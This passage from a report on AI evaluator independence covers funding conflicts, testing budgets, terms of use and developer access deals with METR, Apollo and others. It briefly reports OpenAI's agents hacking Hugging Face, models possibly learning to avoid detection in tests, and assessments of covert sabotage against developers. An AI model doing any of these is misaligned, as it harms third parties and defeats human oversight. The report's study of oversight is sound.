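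Epoch AI's main safeguard was a held-out set of 50 problems. In a reply on LessWrong, Epoch AI described this set as unseen by OpenAI, but in a fuller statement it explained that OpenAI would receive the problems without the solutions. It also said there that it was still finalizing the set, so the set could not have been used to check o3's score when OpenAI announced it.

Even a finished set of 50 problems is a weak check. Suppose a model scores about 25% on both the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has and the 50 held-out ones. The standard error of the difference is:

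SE = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

The two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before an evaluator could rule out chance at the 95% level, so an unfair advantage of 5 points would usually go unnoticed. The comparison also works only if the two groups of problems are equally hard.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a developer could benefit from access without breaking a promise not to train, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model or adjust its settings. OpenAI also ran the test that produced the 25.2% score, as Open Philanthropy noted when it cited the result. OpenAI's funding gave it privileged access and delayed disclosure, but the funding's effect on the score remains unknown.

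Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish such agreements without waiting for complaints. Its list of funders now discloses the original OpenAI commission and two 2026 FrontierMath projects for OpenAI, one of them an audit of the benchmark's data. Coefficient also gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot of a version made up of unsolved problems. OpenAI kept ownership of the original 300 problems. Epoch AI can test any model on them and publish the score, but it can't show them to another evaluator without written permission from OpenAI, whose models it also ranks.

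### Former colleagues and shared offices

Personal ties can create sympathy even when no money changes hands. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR employs other former staff of the large developers, according to Infobae. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research center that hosts some AI company staff. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

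In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that has called on developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Page Hedley, who heads the member organization Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. These careers show how small the field is. Neither critic identifies a result that someone changed to help a friend or former employer.

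METR argues for hiring former insiders because developers' safety arguments are increasingly complex and depend on the details of how they train their models. Few people understand those details without having worked on similar systems, so METR competes with the developers for staff. This is a good reason to employ former insiders but a weaker reason to let them assess close friends, because an evaluator with enough staff could assign someone else.

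METR's clearest account of developers' influence concerns working relationships rather than fees. In early 2026, it ran a pilot in which several companies gave it information for a joint report on the risks of their internal AI systems. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot's design and some smaller judgments. For example, METR let companies leave the pilot without public notice, so the report may not name every company that took part.

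## How funding limits the scale and continuity of testing

An evaluator's funding may run out before she has finished, even if the funder never interferes with her conclusions. She may then have to leave out some models or languages, run each test only once, or stop testing new releases.

### What $50,000 buys

Suppose a group has $50,000 for testing and each run costs $494, the average for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). It can afford 101 runs, and could use them in any of these ways:

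| Priority | Plan | Runs | What the group gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many models | 11 models on nine benchmarks, once each | 99 | Knowing how much scores vary by chance |
| Consistency | 12 models on one benchmark, eight times each | 96 | The other eight benchmarks |
| Many languages | Five models on one benchmark in 20 languages, once each | 100 | Repeats and most other models |
| Many years | Five new models a year on four benchmarks for five years, once each | 100 | Most of each year's new models |

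The plan for 20 languages is optimistic. Adan and colleagues note that people who use languages with little training data pay more for the same useful output. If each language needs twice as many tokens as English, the same budget covers 10 languages instead of 20. API prices are also in dollars, so a group in Kenya or Nigeria can lose part of its budget when the local currency falls.

Testing in multiple languages requires money for human graders as well as for tokens. In a joint test by government institutes in early 2025, the automated judge disagreed with human graders on more than 5% of replies in six of ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In a later test of agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the judge model, and was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An evaluator who skips human graders to save money may therefore get misleading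 scores in some languages, and would need human graders to find out which ones.

Expensive benchmarks limit how many models evaluators can compare and how many times they can test each one. A budget of $50,000 pays for only five runs of PaperBench, which tests agents on replicating research papers. Hugging Face estimates that comparing six models on it, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000.

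### Why HAL stopped adding models

Kapoor and colleagues report that they ran most of HAL's original tests only once because repeating them would have cost too much. To save money on Online Mind2Web, the web navigation test, they replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4. Foundations and Princeton University paid for the project, and OpenAI and Google gave it API credits. The team lists no credits from Anthropic, whose Opus 4.1 cost more per token than any other developer's model in the tests. A group on a tight budget may test models more thoroughly when their developers provide credits.

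In October 2025, the team planned to keep HAL going for two more years and to add new models. It has since paused those additions. The only reason the team gives on Princeton University's HAL website is that it is "currently focusing on measuring reliability in AI agents", and it does not mention money. The pause probably began between early December 2025 and late April 2026. The team announced new results in early December, in posts collected in Princeton University's *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter*, and Hugging Face reported the pause in late April.

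Hugging Face links the pause to cost, arguing that HAL's scores were too noisy and that reducing the noise is expensive. This is an outsider's interpretation, and the team's later spending suggests that it had not simply run out of money. The reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues used 14,325 rollouts, not counting its tests of reworded requests and broken tools. That is two thirds as many as in the original HAL tests, on two benchmarks instead of nine. The team had chosen to measure fewer things more carefully. A larger budget might have let it keep the broader coverage as well, but it would also have needed more staff.

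The team may also have seen less value in updating a leaderboard of aging benchmarks. In December 2025, it declared CORE-Bench solved, 15 months after introducing it. Several members then joined a new project, CRUX. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain that the leading models have begun to reach the top of most major benchmarks, so CRUX will give agents long tasks in the real world.

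In the first CRUX test, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one human intervention. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app took $25 of that, and the agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had approved it. In a larger experiment of this kind, an Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run.

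The researchers say cost prevents them from running such tests hundreds of times. At $1,000 per attempt, a hundred attempts at the app would cost $100,000. A hundred attempts at the compiler, at $20,000 each, would cost $2 million. One success shows that an agent can do a task but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

### Other evaluations that stopped

HELM, Stanford University's broad benchmark, stopped adding results on June 1, 2026. Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers keep the software and old results available but add no new features or evaluations. The maintainers say they can no longer support research collaborations because of a "lack of bandwidth", which usually means a shortage of staff time. They don't explain why HELM entered maintenance mode or mention money.

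Hugging Face estimates that HELM's first tests, which covered 30 models in 2022, cost roughly $100,000 in API fees and computing. Anyone can still use the results, but the maintainers warn that parts of the software may break as companies change their APIs and withdraw models. Someone who wants to compare a new model with the old ones may therefore have to repair the software first.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open-weight models on Hugging Face's website, closed in March 2025. In a post there announcing the closure, burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and listed others readers could use. burtenshaw did not attribute the closure to cost.

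Joint testing by government institutes has also slowed. Their international network published three exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In October 2026, Adan and colleagues looked for a later one and found none. The network changed its name in the meantime, but the reason for the gap is unclear.

The clearest case of an evaluation that ended for lack of money is a small one, DailyBench, whose creator gave up after spending about $200. The public record suggests that larger projects ended more because of limited staff time and changing priorities than because of token prices. Staff time also costs money, so a shortage of funds could still have contributed.

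### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues studied evaluators with much smaller budgets than the leading American and British groups. They cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work. They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for evaluations conducted between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and chose 12 projects. Each project had to assess something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions or users, and have enough public documentation to analyze.

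Three researchers separately examined every project and settled disagreements through discussion. They recorded who controlled each project's design (tasks, scoring and analysis) and who controlled its resources (computing, model access, data and funding). They counted a team as controlling its resources if no provider could withdraw them during the funded period.

The researchers then rated the African participants' independence. "Minimal" meant they contributed material but couldn't run or continue the evaluation. "Partial" meant they controlled the design and publication but relied on resources someone else could withdraw. "High" meant they controlled how the evaluation was designed, run and published.

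| Project | Control of design | Control of resources | Main resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint test (Kenya's part) | Outside | Outside | Singapore's testing platform | None |
| Joint test of agents (Kenya's part) | Shared | Outside | Singapore's testing platform | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech audit of medical AI | Outside | Outside | Not described | Not rated |
| Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound | Outside | Outside | One graphics card in Spain | Not rated |
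| Uhura | African | Outside | OpenAI credits | Partial |
| AfroBench | African | Outside | Google Cloud and OpenAI credits | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African | Outside | Five grants and credit programs | Partial |
| InkubaLM | African | Shared | Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Sunbird AI speech recognition | African | African | Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti | African | African | University computers and paid cloud services | High |
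| Critique of OpenAI's HealthBench | African | None used | Public documents | For the critique only |
| Review of AI in higher education | African | None used | Published studies | For the analysis only |

African teams led the design of eight projects, but only the two whose teams also controlled the resources rated above "partial". The last two projects in the table ran no models. In one, Kenyan researchers criticized HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and proposed an alternative.

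This pattern is based on only twelve projects and follows largely from the rating rules. Under those rules, a project that depends on resources someone can withdraw is rated "partial" at best, so Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench could not have rated higher.

The team's coding of resources also seems inconsistent. Under its stated rule, an evaluator that runs on a provider's credits has partial control of its resources. The team applied this rule to InkubaLM but coded Uhura and AfroBench, which also ran on credits, as having no control. The difference may be that InkubaLM's developer has investors who could replace some of Microsoft's support. If the team had also coded Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as having partial control, no project that ran models would have combined African design with resources controlled entirely by outsiders.

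The kind of test also matters. Sunbird AI trained and tested its own speech recognition models for two African languages using about 20 hours of processor time, which would have cost about $50 at the $2.50 an hour that Hugging Face assumes. The SAfriSenti team adapted existing language models to classify tweets by mood. Neither team needed continuing access to a company's latest chatbot. Their high ratings show that cheap tests can be very independent when a team can run the models itself, but they don't show that the same teams could test GPT-6 or Claude as freely.

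Computing power is not always the main obstacle. The Barcelona researchers used one ordinary graphics card to test whether an AI model could read fetal ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. Ten clinicians and researchers at African institutions collected the images and became co-authors, but Spanish institutions designed the study and did the analysis. According to Adan and colleagues, the hospitals lacked the expertise, institutional capacity and authority to lead the work.

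### Credits that expire

Adan and colleagues report that all twelve projects ran on time-limited resources. IrokoBench, which tests models on three tasks in 17 African languages, relied on five sources: a Lacuna Fund grant, computing credits from Oracle, OpenAI's program for researchers, Google's academic program for its Gemma models, and a grant from Cohere For AI. None of these renews automatically, so the team would have to reapply to each to continue the work.

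Suppose each source has an 80% chance of being available for a second year, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all five is then 0.8⁵, or 33%. The benchmark could continue after losing one source, but without OpenAI's credits, for example, the team would have to pay to test OpenAI's models or leave those models out. Having several sources protects the team from depending on one company, but it also means more applications and deadlines.

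AfroBench combines 22 datasets in 64 African languages and used credits from two companies to test models on them. It also introduced a smaller version, AfroBench-Lite, so that other groups could afford to run it. Five of the twelve projects measured models' capabilities, and none of those five documented any computing resources that would outlast the project. Each can show how well models performed at one time, but its team would need new support to test the next generation.

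### Who ran the models in three joint tests

Adan and colleagues examined the international network's three joint tests to find out whether the African pattern merely reflected a lack of money. Most of the network's ten member institutes are in high-income countries. The team made one record for each institute in each test, for a total of 29 because the United States did not take part in the third.

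Seven of the 29 records list no role, because the report on the first test named only its three leaders: the United States, Britain and Singapore. In 13 of the other 22, the institute ran models. Every institute that led a test also ran models in it. Australia did so in both 2025 tests, and France, South Korea and the European Union's AI Office did so in the test of agents.

Kenya and Canada, the two members with no record of running models, worked mainly on languages. Canada translated and graded material in Cantonese and Farsi and wrote the analysis for both, and Kenya did similar work in Kiswahili. In the test of agents, Singapore ran Kenya's ten new fraud and phishing tasks on its own platform. Four institutes helped design that test without leading it, and Kenya is the only one of them with no record of running models.

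The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', so a missing record doesn't prove that Kenya and Canada ran no tests. But the reports don't give Kenya any right to rerun the tests. When a new model comes out, Kenya's institute may need Singapore's help to test whether it handles Kenya's own fraud tasks any better. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

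### Standing public budgets

Britain's AI Security Institute has funding for several years and doesn't have to apply for each project. In October 2025, its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, published plans that allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the next four (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million total for those four years matches the figure Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025.

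The ministry said this was enough to maintain current operations. The yearly amount fell by 9% after 2025/26 and then stayed flat. At 2% inflation, £60 million in the last year would buy about 6% less than in the first year of the plan.

In October 2026, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would increase the original four-year total by half. Press reports don't give the number of years the new money covers. If the institute spent it evenly over the last three years of the plan, its budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

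Even at one dollar to the pound, £60 million would pay for 1,500 repeats of HAL's original tests. The institute can't spend all of that money on testing, because it also has to pay for staff, research and tools for other evaluators. Still, Hugging Face overstates the problem when it says that government safety institutes, like academics and journalists, run out of money before they reach a technical limit. That may be true of smaller institutes. Kenya's has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but Adan and colleagues found no public record that it has dedicated computing.

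A standing budget is more secure than a project grant, but the government can still change it. DSIT calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money between years or away from programs that don't deliver the expected results. A future government could also cut the institute's budget or give it different priorities.

Some public bodies will rely on developers' credits too. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*, so the credits could be worth more than the public money. They create less of a conflict of interest than they would at the AI Security Institute, because the initiative is meant to detect and counter biological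 threats, not to judge the two companies' models. But if the companies withdrew, the government would have to replace the credits or reduce the work.

### What multi-year money would and would not buy

Multi-year funding would let an evaluator keep the people who understand its tasks and software. When a benchmark team breaks up after a one-year grant, the next team may spend months learning how the harness works. A stable team can also test models before developers withdraw them. If a group has no funding in 2027, the models it missed may no longer be available to test in 2028.

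Adan and colleagues want governments and international bodies to give African institutions funding for several years, dedicated computing and authority over what they test. Without dedicated computing, a salaried team would still need credits or another institute's platform.

A fixed yearly budget may still buy less testing over time. At the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the cost of running the record-holding model has tripled every year. If that continued, a budget that paid for 100 runs in the first year would pay for 33 in the second, 11 in the third and 4 in the fourth. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic has since cut the price of tokens for its best model. Even so, a funder who wants the same amount of frontier testing every year should plan for the cost to rise.

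Long grants can also outlast the tests they fund. CORE-Bench went from new to solved in 15 months, so most of a five-year grant for that benchmark alone would have gone to a test that no longer distinguished the best agents. Funding a team that can replace its benchmarks is safer, but the funder has less control over what it gets and may find it harder to stop paying for poor work, which is a reason to review the grant partway through.

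A longer grant also cannot buy early access to a model, which only its developer can give. None of the five African projects that measured capabilities documents access to a model before its release or to the inner workings of a proprietary model. Their results came out after companies had decided to release the models.

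## Access to models and the right to publish findings

An outside evaluator who waits for a model's release can open an account, pay for tokens and publish whatever she finds, provided she follows the developer's terms of use. One who wants to start earlier, or to see more than a customer sees, needs an agreement with the developer. The agreement usually gives her better evidence, but it also lets the developer control part of what she can say about it.

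### Testing as an ordinary customer

Developers write their terms of use largely to prevent abuse. In 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter complaining that these terms also got in the way of safety research. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, company policies banned certain types of testing, copyright violations and the generation of misleading content. The signatories said companies applied these bans too broadly.

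Tests for misuse are the most likely to get an evaluator's account suspended because they look like misuse. An evaluator who wants to know how often a chatbot will write a false news story about a closed polling place has to ask for such stories, perhaps 200 times in an afternoon. The company's software detects only an account that keeps requesting election misinformation, and the company may suspend it. If she was using the account to test six of the company's models, she loses access to all six and can't rerun her earlier tests if someone disputes the results. Ordinary questions about registration deadlines carry less risk, though the Stanford team that compared APIs with websites still slowed its queries to avoid setting off bot defenses.

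Some researchers also fear legal action. When The New York Times probed ChatGPT for copyright problems, OpenAI claimed this was "hacking". An evaluator can avoid suspension by downloading an open-weight model and running it on her own computers, but the model's license still applies. Meta, for example, updated its terms and threatened to revoke permission if someone used its latest model to infringe intellectual property.

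ReadWrite describes a "chilling effect" in which researchers hold back for fear of a ban or a lawsuit. The article does not say how many accounts companies had suspended, and nobody can easily count the tests researchers decided not to run.

### Safe harbors and flaw reports

The letter asked companies for a safe harbor, a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which accompanied the letter, calls for both legal protection, a promise not to sue researchers, and technical protection, a promise not to close their accounts. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Researchers need both because a company that promises not to sue can still end a project by suspending the researcher's account.

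A developer's promise of safe harbor for good-faith research is stronger when an outsider settles disputes about what counts as good faith. If the developer decides, it can welcome friendly researchers and exclude critics. A safe harbor also binds only the company that offers it, so a copyright owner, for example, could still sue. It does not give researchers more access than other customers have. They would still be testing the released product, without the developer's records or earlier versions of the model.

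The signatories also wanted a direct way to report flaws. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained that people could get results only through "gotcha" moments that publicly embarrassed a company. A useful report includes the model version, the date, the prompt, the reply, and whether the reporter used the website or an API.

Flaw reports work best for single faults. If 30 of an evaluator's 200 prompts produce harmful replies and the developer blocks those 30, a new set of 200 prompts may produce almost as many failures as before. The evaluator therefore needs to report the examples and also publish the failure rate. She and the developer also have to agree on when she can publish. In software security, researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a fault before they describe it publicly. Without a deadline, a reporting scheme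 could delay publication indefinitely.

### Time, access and information

Safe harbors matter less to an evaluator who tests with the developer's consent. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release. It describes this work as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

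Even evaluators who choose their own methods depend on what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

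METR complained in 2025 that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini than it had for the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that the models could score higher if it put more effort into drawing out their abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. An evaluator who runs out of time may miss an ability but will rarely find one that isn't there, so rushing a test for dangerous abilities tends to make a model look safer.

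Access has improved since the first tests. The Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes a passage saying that the center could not reliably judge the risks of the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to the final version. OpenAI also provided a "railfree" version of the model, its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used the model through an API, and its list of what OpenAI provided does not mention fine-tuning.

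Evaluators need more than access to a finished model to answer some questions. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests, training may have improved its behavior or taught it to avoid detection. METR argues that evaluators cannot tell which happened from an ordinary pre-release test, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how extra time on site can give investigators more complete evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' records. The visit was planned for two days, but after the investigators questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data, the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days.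 OpenAI provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts only on the last visit.

OpenAI also limited the scope to dates it chose and excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation and its planned remedies. METR has since said that in a fuller inquiry, investigators should be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, read complete transcripts and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

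### The right to block a report

Evaluators who see confidential information usually sign a nondisclosure agreement, a contract that limits what they can tell others. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report. METR noted at the time that no other report on its website had required such approval. OpenAI set the same condition for GPT-5.6 Sol.

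In a note to the later report, METR acknowledges that OpenAI had "the legal right to block us from sharing conclusions about risk" if those conclusions depended on non-public information. METR could publish anything that relied only on information that had since become public. It also had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But a new manager at OpenAI could have ignored this understanding more easily than a contract. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it strongly supports trying out such arrangements.

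Other contracts contain similar terms. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that one contract seen by Reuters can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. The extent of this restriction depends on what counts as confidential. If that includes everything the evaluator learned from the company's staff and systems, she may be able to report that a model misbehaves but not why.

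A developer can also redact particular information without blocking the whole report. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and the two sides negotiated the wording that described each redaction. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 such passages, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with special brackets. Readers can't check these paraphrases against the originals.

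According to the report's front page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. METR made a similar statement in its Frontier Risk Report earlier in 2026, where it admitted that deciding which removals to mention was subjective. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not flag the removal of some supporting details that it found interesting.

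METR still had more freedom over that report than over the earlier ones, because the companies had no right to approve it. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. Earlier, in October 2025, Anthropic wrote its own report on the risk of sabotage by its models and asked METR to review it. METR saw material that the public did not, and found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). A review like this gives readers an outside opinion on whether the missing material matters, though they still have to trust the reviewer.

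### Conditions that evaluators ask for

Developers can choose among evaluators, so an evaluator who insists on good terms may lose work to one who doesn't. Common standards reduce this pressure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* describes one such standard, AEF-1, which METR's staff contributed to and which covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A contract can fall short on any of these if it lets the developer choose the method, denies the evaluator the version of the model she needs, or stops her from telling readers about such limits. Transparency partly makes up for poor access, because an evaluator who can say what she did not see won't mislead readers about how thorough her test was.

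In September 2026, evaluators published a letter with their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. In October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and the limits of access. Timely publication matters because a report that appears after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it.

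### Anthropic's tiers and OpenAI's four agreements

That September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation but did not explain how it should work.

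Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish on October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic had apparently softened its position by October 8, and it announced its agreement with METR the following week.

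NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic is creating three tiers of access. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

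OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four organizations may see checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and talk to researchers, depending on the evaluation. Each agreement covers a narrower subject than METR's work at Anthropic.

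| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Must the developer approve the report? | Redactions | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Narrow questions | Yes | Anthropic can require changes before approval | Not reported |
| Anthropic, second tier (no evaluator reported) | More information than in the first tier | No | Allowed, but the evaluator can challenge them publicly | Not reported |
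| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | No | Narrow categories only; METR can describe and dispute them | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | No | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect | Staff whom OpenAI has authorized |
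| OpenAI and METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | No | Confidential information | Not in the announced list of access |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | No, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models | Confidential information | Researchers who can provide context |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No | Confidential information | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; interview terms not reported |

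OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can generally disclose whether the company made major redactions. This rule is therefore probably not unique to Apollo, although Apollo has described its own terms in the most detail.

Anthropic's top tier gives more access than any of OpenAI's agreements, but its bottom tier gives weaker publication rights than Apollo has at OpenAI. Anthropic can refuse to approve SecureBio's review, while OpenAI can remove evidence from Apollo's reports but has agreed not to remove anything simply because a finding is unfavorable. Anthropic defends its approach by saying new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to establish a working relationship.

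The length of access also varies. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if they all work full-time. The three Hugging Face investigators spent at most 18 person-days at OpenAI's offices. Transluce has six weeks, and both sides intend to add about eight more in early 2027, with access to more models. METR's second assessment at OpenAI, a test of the company's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

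### Interviews and attestations

Employees know things a company doesn't write down, such as which tests it postponed and which warnings it ignored. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that interviews "help you find your blind spots", and that only two of the four assessors in OpenAI's agreements seem to have permission to talk to employees. NPR reported her comments in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), published by Boise State Public Radio.

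METR has fewer restrictions at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has authorized, though it can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If any other employee contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees with complaints about management from contacting Apollo.

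Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from conversations. If an authorized engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a planned test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently, for example from dated records. Otherwise, Apollo can say only that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

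The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may be wrong about what another team did, and a false claim could harm the company. But it also gives OpenAI a partial veto over the evidence that is hardest to find elsewhere. Apollo could still tell readers that something is missing, and several refused attestations in one report would be a bad sign even if readers never learned what the employees had said.

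### Why developers limit access

Developers' main reason is to protect trade secrets. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies feared evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. To prevent leaks, the two sides discussed having company employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. An observer would make it harder to interview staff in private. A ban on working for two companies would protect secrets, but it would also reduce the number of available evaluators in a field with few specialists. METR as an organization now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban could apply only to individual staff.

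METR accepts part of the developers' argument and considers it very reasonable for a company to check a report for sensitive intellectual property. A company that trusts evaluators to keep secrets may also show them more. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a company's method of rewarding a model during training may be valuable to competitors and also explain why the model misbehaves. An evaluator who has to remove that method from her report can still publish her conclusion, but other researchers can't check her reasoning.

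Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models even from METR. Withholding customer data is easy to defend because customers have not agreed to an outside audit, though it could hide some misuse of the models by customers. Legal privilege covers confidential communication with the company's lawyers. The architecture is purely a trade secret, and METR can usually study how a model behaves without knowing its design.

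OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of security risks or technical difficulty. Each additional person with access to an unreleased model gives a thief another account to attack. One way to manage this risk is to issue evaluators company laptops, as Anthropic did for METR's staff, so that the company can apply the same security rules to them as to its employees.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

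Critics say that the November agreements fall well short of employee-like access. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss their work. Von Arx asked people to imagine being an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

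OpenAI fired two other safety researchers at about the same time. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was inappropriate sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week of his departure, evaluators were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

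A separate complaint is that the assessments cover narrow subjects. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is smaller. However, METR sets its own priorities within the one training run it will study.

Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company is giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also told NPR in a statement that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

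The reply fairly describes a first attempt. The four groups will see far more than a customer does, and OpenAI had no legal duty to admit them. But the reply doesn't address the complaint about the promise, because Altman promised "employee-like access", and short assignments with approved contacts don't match that phrase. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a competitor with similar secrets was willing to go further. Apollo itself called its pilot an ambitious first step toward broader access.

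### Whether the hope of access softens reports

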